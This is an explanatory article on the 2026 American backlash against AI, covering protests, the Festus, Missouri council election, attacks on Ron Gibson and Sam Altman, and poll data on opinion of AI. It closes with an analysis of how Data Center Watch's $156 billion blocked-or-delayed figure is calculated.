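# Political and industry responses to the 2026 American AI backlash

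## The American backlash against AI by May 2026

The American AI backlash is the rise in hostility to artificial intelligence in the United States during 2026. It has appeared in polls, protests, local elections and a few acts of violence. Much of the anger is directed at data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and host other online services. Politicians of both parties responded with bills and construction pauses. AI companies argued their case in public, spent money on political campaigns and promised to pay for electricity.

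In *The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam*, a Wall Street Journal report of 19 May 2026, Amrith Ramkumar, Katherine Blunt and Lindsay Ellis wrote that poll after poll that spring challenged AI executives' claim that their technology would become popular by improving people's lives. Political Wire (2026) quoted the report's central passage that day, and the Greek newspaper To Vima carried the full text. Gregory Ferenstein, who ran one of the polls with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, told the reporters he didn't think he had ever seen a feeling "intensify this quickly", and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said people felt "under siege". Executives at several leading AI labs expressed surprise at the negative opinions when reporters for Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* raised them, because they considered AI as inevitable as the internet.

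The Journal report covers booed speeches, a city election, a firebombing and a shooting. Local records and court papers add details about these events and correct the report on two points.

### Graduations, a city council and two attacks

On 15 May, graduates at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as he told them that AI would bring change "larger, faster and more consequential than what came before". The same month, Gloria Caulfield, a Florida real estate executive, was booed at the University of Central Florida for calling AI "the next Industrial Revolution", according to Chugani in *The anti AI rebellion surfacing in America*.

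Some graduates gave NPR their reasons, though a booing crowd is not a representative sample. In Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), a graduate named Simmons, who plans to become a pediatrician, said the ceremony should celebrate the graduates' brains, not a technology that "is going to take their jobs". Kareen Gill, a political science graduate of American University, recalled early excitement about AI and thought much of her generation had since become pessimistic.

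The election took place in Festus, a small city south of St. Louis, Missouri. In late 2025 CRG, the data center arm of the construction company Clayco, announced a plan to build a $6 billion hyperscale data center on about 360 acres there. "Hyperscale" means very large, often drawing hundreds of megawatts of power, though each law that uses the word sets its own threshold. The city council approved a development agreement with CRG on 30 March 2026. On 7 April all four incumbents on the ballot, who held half of the council's eight seats, lost to candidates who opposed the project.

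Voters removed four council members a week after the council approved the data center, the Journal reports. The timeline in Leader Publications' *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project* gives the March vote as 6–2, and one of the four, Brian Wehner, voted no, although the Journal describes all four as having approved the project. The council had passed the earlier steps unanimously, and Wehner's defeat suggests that voters were judging more than the final vote. City emails released in December 2025 indicated that council members had met in small groups to avoid a quorum, which kept the meetings private. In another record, city officials called the opponents "uneducated". Dan Moore, one of the winners, attributed the result to secrecy and ignored complaints as well as to the project itself, according to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council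 member* (2026). The city administrator, Greg Camp, had called the tax revenue a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

On the same day as the Festus election, voters in Independence, on the other side of the state, removed council members who had backed tax breaks for a data center, and the mayor of Pacific, near St. Louis, lost to a challenger who ran on transparency (KBIA, 2026).

The vote has not stopped the Festus project. Within two days of the election, a group called Wake Up JeffCo and four property owners sued to reverse the rezoning and the developer's contract (NPR Illinois, *Data center opposition group sues Missouri city and proposed developer*, 2026). Opponents also gathered signatures to recall the mayor and three remaining council members, but the council rejected the petitions 4–3 on 8 June. In August, a council majority annexed more land for the project (Carbery, *Festus approves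 more data center-related annexations*, 2026). CRG's president said on 15 October that preliminary work was tentatively on target for November (Carbery, *Data center work tentatively on tap; CRG president gives Festus project update*, 2026). A summary judgment hearing, at which a judge can decide the lawsuit without a trial, is set for 10 December (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*).

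The violence came in the same two weeks. On Monday 6 April Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, reported that someone had fired 13 rounds at his front door and left a note reading "No Data Centers". His son was in the house, but nobody was hurt. A second, cruder note followed two days later. Gibson had backed a data center project in the city. The Metropolitan Development Commission, a separate city body, approved it on 1 April, Good Morning America (2026) reported, though the Journal attributed the approval to Gibson. The neighborhood group fighting the project condemned the shooting and refused to let violence "define this movement", in a statement published by Mirror Indy (2026). Police called the shooting isolated and targeted, and had not identified a suspect when CBS News covered it in early April.

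Four days after that shooting, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco property of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI agent's sworn account (Villalobos, 2026), the device set fire to the top of a driveway gate at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. At about 5:00 a.m. the same man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a lighter on him. He also carried a document that listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors, and discussed "our impending extinction".

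Moreno-Gama faces federal and state charges. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that in federal law includes firebombs. California prosecutors brought eight more charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, Newsday (2026) reported. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now in treatment. The judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

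Two crimes are weak evidence of what most Americans think, especially when one has no known culprit and the lawyer for the defendant in the other describes psychosis. But the crimes frightened the industry and local officials. Their apparent motives also differed. The note at Gibson's door was about a building, while Moreno-Gama's document was about AI destroying humanity.

### What a data center is, who approves it and who pays for its power

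A data center houses rows of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The computers run day and night, so demand for electricity is nearly constant. A site that draws 300 megawatts uses about as much power as 250,000 average American homes.

Developers get permission to build data centers mostly from local governments, and the process in Festus was typical. The planning and zoning commission first recommended rules for data centers on matters such as noise, lighting and notice to neighbors, and the council adopted them. The council then annexed about 240 acres, rezoned the site from residential and non-urban to industrial use, and signed the development agreement. CRG then still needed construction permits. At each step, opponents can turn out for a meeting or challenge a decision in court. In other places, a county board or an appointed commission decides.

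A local government can also pass a moratorium, a temporary pause on approving or building data centers. St. Charles, Missouri, passed a yearlong one, which ended an earlier CRG proposal there. Hill County, Texas, tried the same but gave up after two weeks, when a developer sued for $100 million (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

Electricity rates are decided separately. In much of the country, the local utility is a monopoly and a state commission sets its rates. The commission works out how much the utility needs to collect each year to cover fuel and operating costs, taxes, depreciation on its plants and power lines, and a permitted profit on the money invested in them. It then divides that total among households, businesses and large industrial users. Anyone who pays a utility bill is called a ratepayer.

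A new data center can raise the total a utility must collect from its customers. Suppose a utility builds a $900 million power plant to serve one, writes off the cost over 30 years and is allowed to earn 10 percent on its investment. In the first year, it needs $30 million for depreciation and $90 million for the return, or $120 million before fuel and taxes. If the data center pays $100 million toward the plant, other ratepayers owe the remaining $20 million. If the developer cancels after the plant is built, other ratepayers may owe nearly all of the $120 million. To prevent this, some utilities now have large-load tariffs, which set special terms for very large customers.

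Ratepayers can object while the commission is deciding. In documents that the AI startup Halcyon collected, the Journal found sharply worded comments from thousands of people about data center costs.

### Complaints about buildings and complaints about AI

The complaints in these comments, speeches and campaigns fall into two groups, and a response that satisfies one may do nothing for the other.

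The first group concerns data centers' effects on the people who live near them and on the power grid. Electricity bills are the main concern, followed by water and land, especially in farm country. In *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, the New York Times reporter Tripp Mickle described Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, who discovered that officials had approved a data center 300 yards from their home. It would use more than four million gallons of water a day, and they feared for the local aquifers. The Snyders, who call themselves "hard-core Republicans", sued and funded a campaign to unseat three county officials. Air pollution is another concern. The NAACP, the civil rights organization, has sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that it ran gas turbines near Memphis without a valid air permit.

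The second group of complaints is about AI itself. Workers fear for their jobs, and a run of layoffs that executives attributed to AI has added to that fear. In April Meta announced a cut of 10 percent of its workforce. Mickle also cites a fall of about 150,000 in American tech jobs from 2022 through 2025, though that count doesn't separate AI from other causes. Parents worry about schooling and children's mental health, and some of their anger predates AI. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for an addictive product that harmed a young user. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who now chairs the anti-AI group Humans First, named the "monster of social media" among her reasons for joining. Musicians object that AI companies trained their systems on copyrighted songs, and a pastor in Austin, Texas, began speaking out after an AI companion nearly broke up a friend's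 marriage. A smaller number of people fear that AI could cause human extinction.

Both groups worry about concentrated wealth. Critics who have little else in common told Mickle that the profits of AI would go to Silicon Valley's richest while everyone else bore the harms. A farmer may face a higher power bill and a dry well, and an illustrator may lose a commission.

Many people hold complaints of both kinds and take them to whichever public body is required to hear them. Ndubisi Okoye, a designer and muralist in Detroit, wrote to regulators opposing a power contract for a data center that Oracle plans near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Okoye objects to data centers on environmental grounds and also worries about losing work as an artist. A utility commission can change the terms of a power contract, but it has no authority over AI's effect on artists' work. Likewise, a technology company that pays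 the full cost of its electricity addresses ratepayers' concerns but not those of graduates looking for a first job. A town that rejects a data center keeps its water, but its residents' employers can still buy AI services that run elsewhere.

Complaints about data centers have nonetheless gone furthest in politics, probably because towns can vote on zoning but have little control over the future of work. Platformer reported that the number of organized groups opposing data centers had doubled to 833, across 49 states, according to Data Center Watch, a firm that tracks the opposition. The firm also estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $156 billion in 2025, a figure that Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* presented as a cost to the industry. The Star's *From graduation boos to voter unease* (2026) reported that by 20 May even Trump administration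 officials friendly to AI were starting to retreat.

### The year in order

These dates place the events above among those that came before and after the Journal's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, predicts that AI will create jobs; Steve Bannon, the populist commentator, speaks of "building anger" among working people | Mickle |
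| 9 February | Festus residents submit 1,400 signatures for a public vote on a ten-year data center ban | Leader Publications |
| March | President Trump proclaims that technology companies must pay the full cost of power for their data centers; the White House issues an AI policy framework | Mickle |
| 30 March | Festus council approves the CRG agreement | Leader Publications |
| 6 April | Shots at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis | CBS News |
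| 7 April | Four Festus incumbents lose their seats | KCUR |
| 10 April | Firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home | Villalobos |
| 15 May | Arizona graduates boo Eric Schmidt | To Vima |
| 18 May | Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, calls for a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers | To Vima |
| 19 May | The Wall Street Journal report | Political Wire |
| 4 June | Hill County, Texas, rescinds its moratorium | The Texas Tribune |
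| 24 August | Festus council annexes more land for the CRG project | Carbery |
| 3 November | Midterm elections | |
| 10 December | Summary judgment hearing in the Festus lawsuit | Carbery |

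## Would useful products make AI popular? What the polls show

Executives claimed that AI "would gain popularity by improving people's lives", according to a Wall Street Journal passage that Political Wire quoted. The passage doesn't name them, but individual executives have publicly made parts of that claim, sometimes with a condition.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, came closest to saying that useful products would win public support, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. TechRadar reported him as saying that AI developers had to do something useful "that changes the outcomes of people and communities", or the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on AI. Nadella also warned that AI could become a speculative bubble unless its use spread beyond big technology companies and wealthy economies, according to The Irish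 Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). He described usefulness as necessary for keeping public consent, but did not promise that it would be enough.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has put more emphasis on wide use and on giving people time to adjust. At a BlackRock conference on 11 March, he said "we want people to just use it for everything" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). According to Gizmodo's summary, Altman argued in his 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity" that superintelligence would emerge slowly enough for people to get used to it. OpenAI argues that everyone should have access to AI because technology has been "a reliable way to deliver prosperity over time".

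Together, these remarks suggest that people who benefit from using AI will think better of it, and that national opinion of AI will improve as use spreads. Polls are consistent with the first prediction but so far give little support to the second.

### How Americans felt about AI in 2026

Poll results on AI depend a good deal on the wording. But *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that used random sampling and found more negative than positive views in every one. In June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer.

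In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society. Fifty-seven percent said bad and 42 percent said good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). It was the most recently conducted poll in Roser's November comparison.

Roser left out polls of people who sign up online to take surveys, because such samples can be badly unrepresentative. One of them found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a random sample and got 3 percent.

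The Economist/YouGov polls, which drew much of the attention in May, rely on an opt-in panel of this kind. YouGov (2026) reported that in the poll of 9–11 May, 71 percent said AI was advancing too fast and 2 percent too slowly. Fifty-one percent were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25 percent were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

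Polls using random samples gave slightly lower figures on speed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent of 5,119 adults told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults said the same on 24–28 September in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. That view was held by 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. In January, six in ten registered voters had said much the same in a poll covered by Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. The questions differ, so gaps of a few points mean little, but these polls show no steep rise during 2026.

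Most people who think AI is moving too fast don't want to end it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac University offered four options that month, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

In a poll that Gregory Ferenstein ran with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, about 30 percent of Democrats and roughly half of Republicans thought America should accelerate AI innovation as quickly as possible, compared with 77 percent of tech founders. These figures come from the Journal report reposted in JL's *How Americans' Anti-AI Rebellion Is Becoming "Acute Crisis" Threatening Growth*. The report gives no sample size, so the percentages may be imprecise. The Republican figure also seems at odds with AP-NORC's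 54 percent, perhaps because a question about American innovation makes people think of competition with China. The wide gap between founders and the public may still help explain why AI executives told Axios that the hostility surprised them.

### Users like AI more than non-users do

The clearest comparison comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). In June and July, the center asked 1,320 adult citizens what AI would do to the United States over the next ten years. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected a negative effect, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of those who had used it many times or almost every day. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Having heard a lot about AI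 made no difference once they accounted for use.

Young people show the same pattern. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers Americans aged 14 to 29. Gallup interviewed 1,572 of them between 24 February and 4 March, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). Only 18 percent agreed with the statement "Artificial intelligence makes me hopeful", a figure that circulated widely after the graduation boos. Among daily users 38 percent agreed, compared with 2 percent of people who never use AI. Anger was less common among daily users (18 percent) than among non-users (59 percent).

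Using AI may make people like it more, or people who already like AI may be more likely to use it. Annenberg adjusted for differences such as age and party, but not for a prior taste for new technology. Surveying people only once can't separate the two explanations.

Even if using AI does improve people's opinions of it, national opinion could still get worse. In Annenberg's sample, 21 percent were non-users, about 45 percent were light users and 34 percent were heavy users. Overall, 39 percent were negative about AI. If every non-user became a light user and adopted light users' views, the negative share would fall only to about 36 percent. If a wave of layoffs then raised the negative share by five points in every group, the national figure would reach about 41 percent, even though heavy users would still view AI more favorably than light users.

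### Wider use has not made AI more popular

Pew has the longest record of both AI use and feelings about AI. The table combines Pew's figures on ChatGPT use (Gottfried and colleagues) with the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

| Year | Have used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited: all adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
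|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | – | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Use of ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, while concern stayed level. In 2026 Pew changed its question about use, so the last change in that column is less certain. The big rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT's release and three years before the backlash.

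Although overall concern is flat, since 2023 it has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, so if use alone drove opinion, one would expect something closer to the reverse.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a sharper decline in opinion of AI over a shorter period. It compares a telephone survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026 with one from April 2025. The share who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 percent, and the share who had used them to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent. But the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44 to 55 percent. The share expecting more good fell from 38 to 34 percent, and fewer people had no opinion. Some people who had no opinion may have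 formed a negative one, but the two surveys polled different people, so they can't show whose views changed.

Gallup's results for young people are the hardest for the industry to explain, because they include regular users. Weekly use barely changed between 2025 and 2026, at about half of those aged 14 to 29, but excitement about AI fell 14 points, to 22 percent, and anger rose nine points, to 31 percent. Daily users presumably find the products useful, yet their excitement fell 18 points and their hope fell 11. The daily users of 2026 may not all be the same people as those of 2025, but the group would have to have changed a lot to account for drops of that size.

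After March, general opinion leveled off, and hostility grew mainly toward data centers. When Quinnipiac University repeated its question in September, 53 percent expected more harm than good, little changed from March. Annenberg's measure of AI's expected effect on the country didn't change significantly between its spring and summer surveys, but opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent, the largest shift on any AI question Annenberg asked.

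### Useful to me, bad for the country

People can find a product helpful and still expect it to harm society. In Pew's February survey, 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said they hurt it. Yet 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16 percent expected a positive one. In ABC's October poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, eight points more than said it was good for society.

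Worry about jobs probably explains part of this. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 70 percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Only 30 percent of employed people worried that AI would make their own job obsolete, but that was up from 21 percent. Pew found that the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026.

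Better products may make this fear worse, because an AI system that can do more of an employee's work is both more useful to the employee and a more plausible replacement. Altman made a similar point at the March conference, saying that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU" (the type of chip that runs AI).

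People who use AI are almost as likely to oppose new data centers in their area as people who don't. Annenberg found that 64 percent of non-users were opposed, compared with 60 percent of both light and heavy users. Someone who uses a chatbot every day gets the same service whether the data center is nearby or in another state.

Gallup's widely quoted *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May, reported that 71 percent opposed building a data center locally, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. The interviews took place on 2–18 March, before the Festus election and the attacks in April. Gallup asked about reasons separately in April. Half of the opponents cited data centers' use of resources, chiefly water and energy, and only a small share objected because of AI itself.

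The wording of the question also affects these results. Gallup's survey offered four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose (Jones, 2026). Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, which helps explain why its spring figure was 22 points lower than Gallup's. A Politico poll found more support than opposition, 37 to 28 percent, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. But support fell to 23 percent if the data center added $5 to a monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50.

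### Disliking AI is different from voting on it

In an NBC News poll published in March, 26 percent of registered voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent had negative ones. Among the topics polled, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular (Smith, 2026). These results measure how people feel about AI when a pollster brings it up, not whether they think about it when they vote.

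Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, tracked how important voters considered 39 issues. AI rose faster than any other over the past year, the Journal reported in May, but it still trailed the economy, immigration and foreign policy. So voters who think AI is bad for society may still choose a senator based on immigration.

Voters who do care about AI may also see no reason to favor either party. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans.

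Local elections are different because a single project can dominate them, as in Festus. So although the national polls show that most Americans are uneasy about AI, they can't show how much it mattered in the November midterms.

### The case that opinion will turn

Defenders of the industry's view can reasonably say that it is too early to judge. Half of American adults still didn't use chatbots in February, and only 24 percent used them daily. The benefits that people most expect may also be years away. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about where more people expected AI to help than to hurt, by 57 to 16 percent. A new cancer treatment could change how people see AI more than faster email does.

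Some trends also favor the industry. Concern about AI among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen every year since 2023. In the 2026 Axios Harris poll, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, according to The Washington Times (2026). People abroad use many of the same products and view AI more favorably. The share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, according to Stanford data that Axios cited. Using AI products may have kept American opinion from falling further during a period of layoffs and rising power bills.

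For these reasons, opinion could later turn in AI's favor, but there is little evidence that it will. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share more excited than concerned rose only from 7 to 8 percent between 2023 and 2026, so most of the change was from worry to mixed feelings. The Axios Harris figures mean little without the share of people whose opinion got worse. If the same products are more popular abroad, something other than their usefulness must be shaping American opinion.

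Altman has also begun to blame the industry's communication. In August he said its leaders had not explained AI's benefits well, and that some public skepticism of rapid change was probably healthy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026). Soon afterwards he told Bloomberg that the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining those benefits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits*. His colleague Chris Lehane puts much of the blame on "doomers" and negative coverage. If either explanation is right, useful products alone haven't been enough to make AI popular.

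An experiment could show whether using AI changes people's views of it. Researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users free access to AI tools, then survey the whole group before the trial and a year later. Because the tools would be assigned at random, a prior liking for technology couldn't explain a difference between the halves. The surveys should cover society, jobs and local data centers as well as personal benefit, since people's answers on these topics differ so much.

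To track opinion in the country as a whole, pollsters need to keep asking the same questions. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, started a monthly survey of AI use this autumn. It will repeat its core questions, so it should give a more consistent record of use than Pew's surveys, whose wording changed. The strongest sign of a turn in opinion would be a recovery in excitement among daily users in Gallup's polls, along with falling concern among under-30s in Pew's while their use holds steady or grows. The industry would also have to say roughly when it expects this to happen, because bad polls can't disprove a prediction that has no date.

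## What the $156 billion figure measures

The $156 billion is the announced value of at least 48 American data center projects that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed amid local opposition in 2025. It does not measure the industry's losses, because a six-month delay to a $5 billion project would add the full $5 billion to the total even if the developer later built everything it planned.

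News coverage has often blurred the difference. Entrepreneur presented the $156 billion as a cost to the industry. In the headline of *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*, TechRadar wrote that opposition "has cost" $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware left delays out of the headline of *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* and called the same projects "successfully blocked".

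Data Center Watch's summary page, *Data center opposition has consolidated*, gives two totals for 2025. The first is $152 billion for projects that local opposition blocked or delayed, and the second is at least $156 billion in "publicly disclosed values" for projects affected by opposition, moratoria and lawsuits. The page doesn't explain the difference, which is under 3 percent. The group used $156 billion again in its next quarterly report, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The count of 48 projects comes from Miquel Vila, the group's lead analyst, according to a Fortune article in May.

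Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, studies political risks to data center projects. It offers free weekly updates, and its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) advertised its latest full report for sale. The likely buyers are developers and investors, who have more reason to pay if the risk looks large. This incentive doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to examine how the group calculates them.

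### How a project enters the tally

Data Center Watch explains its method most clearly in its first major report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers roughly two years up to March 2025. Researchers searched local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements in 28 states for large projects that had run into permitting or regulatory trouble, driven mainly by organized opponents. They listed 16 projects, with the value of each where they could find one.

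The values are mostly sums that developers announced, often early, as planned spending over several years. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes developers who publicize projects without financing, equipment orders or the studies needed for a grid connection. When a town rejects a project like that, the tally rises by billions of dollars that nobody had yet committed.

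Some of the errors make the totals too low. Three of the 16 projects, two of them Amazon's, had no disclosed value and added nothing to the $64 billion. That total includes a data center in Santa Clara, California, at $79 million, which is what its developer paid for the property, not what the building would cost. This is why Data Center Watch describes the 2025 total as "at least" $156 billion.

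### Blocked, delayed or moved

Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked when local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws the proposal in response to local opposition, and as delayed when opposition has disrupted the original schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. In the first report, blocked projects made up $18 billion of the $64 billion total and delayed projects made up $46 billion.

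If a developer revives a blocked project, the group reclassifies it as delayed, so its value stays in the total. If the developer proposes a similar data center at a nearby site, the group treats it as a separate project and still counts the original as blocked. The table shows the status of some projects in that report when the research ended.

| Project | Value counted | Category | Position by March 2025 |
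|---|---|---|---|
| Tract, Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona | $14 billion | Blocked | Tract had announced a similar project in the Buckeye area, with the mayor's support |
| DC Blox, Henrico County, Virginia | $500 million | Blocked | DC Blox had proposed a smaller building on the same site |
| QTS and Compass, Prince William County, Virginia | $24.7 billion | Delayed | County had approved the rezoning; opponents were appealing in court |
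| Culpeper Acquisitions, Culpeper County, Virginia | $12 billion | Delayed | Inactive; the county board had not decided |
| Province Group, Powhatan County, Virginia | $3 billion | Delayed | County had approved it, 3–2 |
| GI Partners, Santa Clara, California | $79 million | Delayed | City had approved it; construction was five months behind |

Tract's $14 billion project accounts for nearly four-fifths of the blocked value, and without it the total falls to less than $4 billion. Residents near the original site did stop the project, so a count of local victories should include it. But $14 billion far overstates the lost investment if Tract spends most of the money a few miles away.

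DC Blox is harder to classify. Its new plan had a third of the original floor space and used a part of the property that needed no rezoning. Under the group's rule about revived projects, it might have counted as "delayed", but the group kept the full $500 million under "blocked".

A delayed project can also be cancelled later. Compass has since withdrawn from the Prince William County project, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A tally made in March 2025 could not have included that withdrawal, so a large total for delayed projects may later turn out to include real losses.

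The free summary for 2025 doesn't split the $156 billion between blocked and delayed projects. If the split were the same as in the first report, about $44 billion would have been blocked. But that is only a guess, because Tract largely determined the split in that report.

### How far opposition was the cause

Data Center Watch usually says that projects were blocked or delayed "amid" local opposition, which is weaker than saying that opposition was the reason. In its first report, the group warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because power supply, regulation, incentives and the market also matter. It repeated much of this in its report on early 2026, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026).

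The evidence is strongest when a public body turns a project down after residents object. In Peculiar, Missouri, opponents of a $1.5 billion data center persuaded the city to remove data centers from its zoning code, so the developer couldn't build. Withdrawals are harder to interpret. Rogelberg describes a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, whose developer withdrew its applications after protests and petitions. The developer blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents may have caused those changes, or the project may have had other weaknesses that made a delay too expensive.

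A developer may also call off a project for reasons unrelated to local opposition. Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI companies, said it had "paused" one in Wyoming after failing to win customers including Google, according to Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*. If residents had been protesting at the time, an observer could easily have attributed the pause to the protests.

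The causes of delay in a large project can be impossible to separate. Knuhtsen and colleagues documented the delays at an Oracle campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that was to run on its own gas turbines. State regulators found that the turbines could emit more pollution than the applications allowed for, then ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments among their reasons. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. In June Oracle was still telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected first power in 2029. They wrote that organized opposition had slowed every step, but the project also had an air pollution problem and no gas supply.

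To measure the effect of opposition, researchers would need to know how often similar projects run late without it. More than a quarter of 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), which drew on the research firm Sightline. But many of those were already under construction, whereas residents usually fight projects that are still seeking permits, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for opposed projects.

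Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* reports that local groups targeted 30 projects between late March and June 2025, and that 66 percent of the protested projects the firm tracked were blocked or delayed. However, opponents may do best against projects that were already weak, and some projects go ahead despite opposition. Fortune reported that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

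### What a delay costs

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces a $1 billion data center and spends $100 million on land, design and equipment deposits. If opponents then sue and construction starts a year late, the tally rises by the full $1 billion.

The developer's actual costs are much smaller. At 8 percent interest, tying up $100 million for a year costs $8 million. If construction prices rise by 5 percent, the remaining $900 million of work costs $45 million more. Lawyers and design changes might add $7 million, for a total of $60 million. If the data center would have made $50 million in profit that year, the cost could reach $110 million, though the developer may recover some of the lost profit by running the building a year longer.

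If the developer gives up instead, it loses the $100 million, minus whatever it gets from selling the land and equipment, along with any profit it can't make elsewhere. It can still spend the other $900 million on another project. The town loses the tax revenue it would have received, and its residents avoid the noise and water use. Data Center Watch's figure doesn't measure any of these effects.

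Actual costs vary widely. A delay that makes a developer miss a deadline in a customer's contract could cost far more than in this example, and a proposal that a developer withdraws before buying land may cost almost nothing. So no fixed percentage would convert the $156 billion into a loss.

### The totals since 2025

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
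| All of 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | at least 45 | $68 billion |

The second quarter of 2025 accounted for $98 billion of that year's total, or 63 percent. That leaves about $58 billion and 28 projects for the other nine months, assuming Data Center Watch didn't later revise its second-quarter figure. The average project was worth $4.9 billion in the second quarter and $2.1 billion in the rest of the year. A few very large proposals can therefore make one quarter look like a turning point, as the group described the second quarter at the time.

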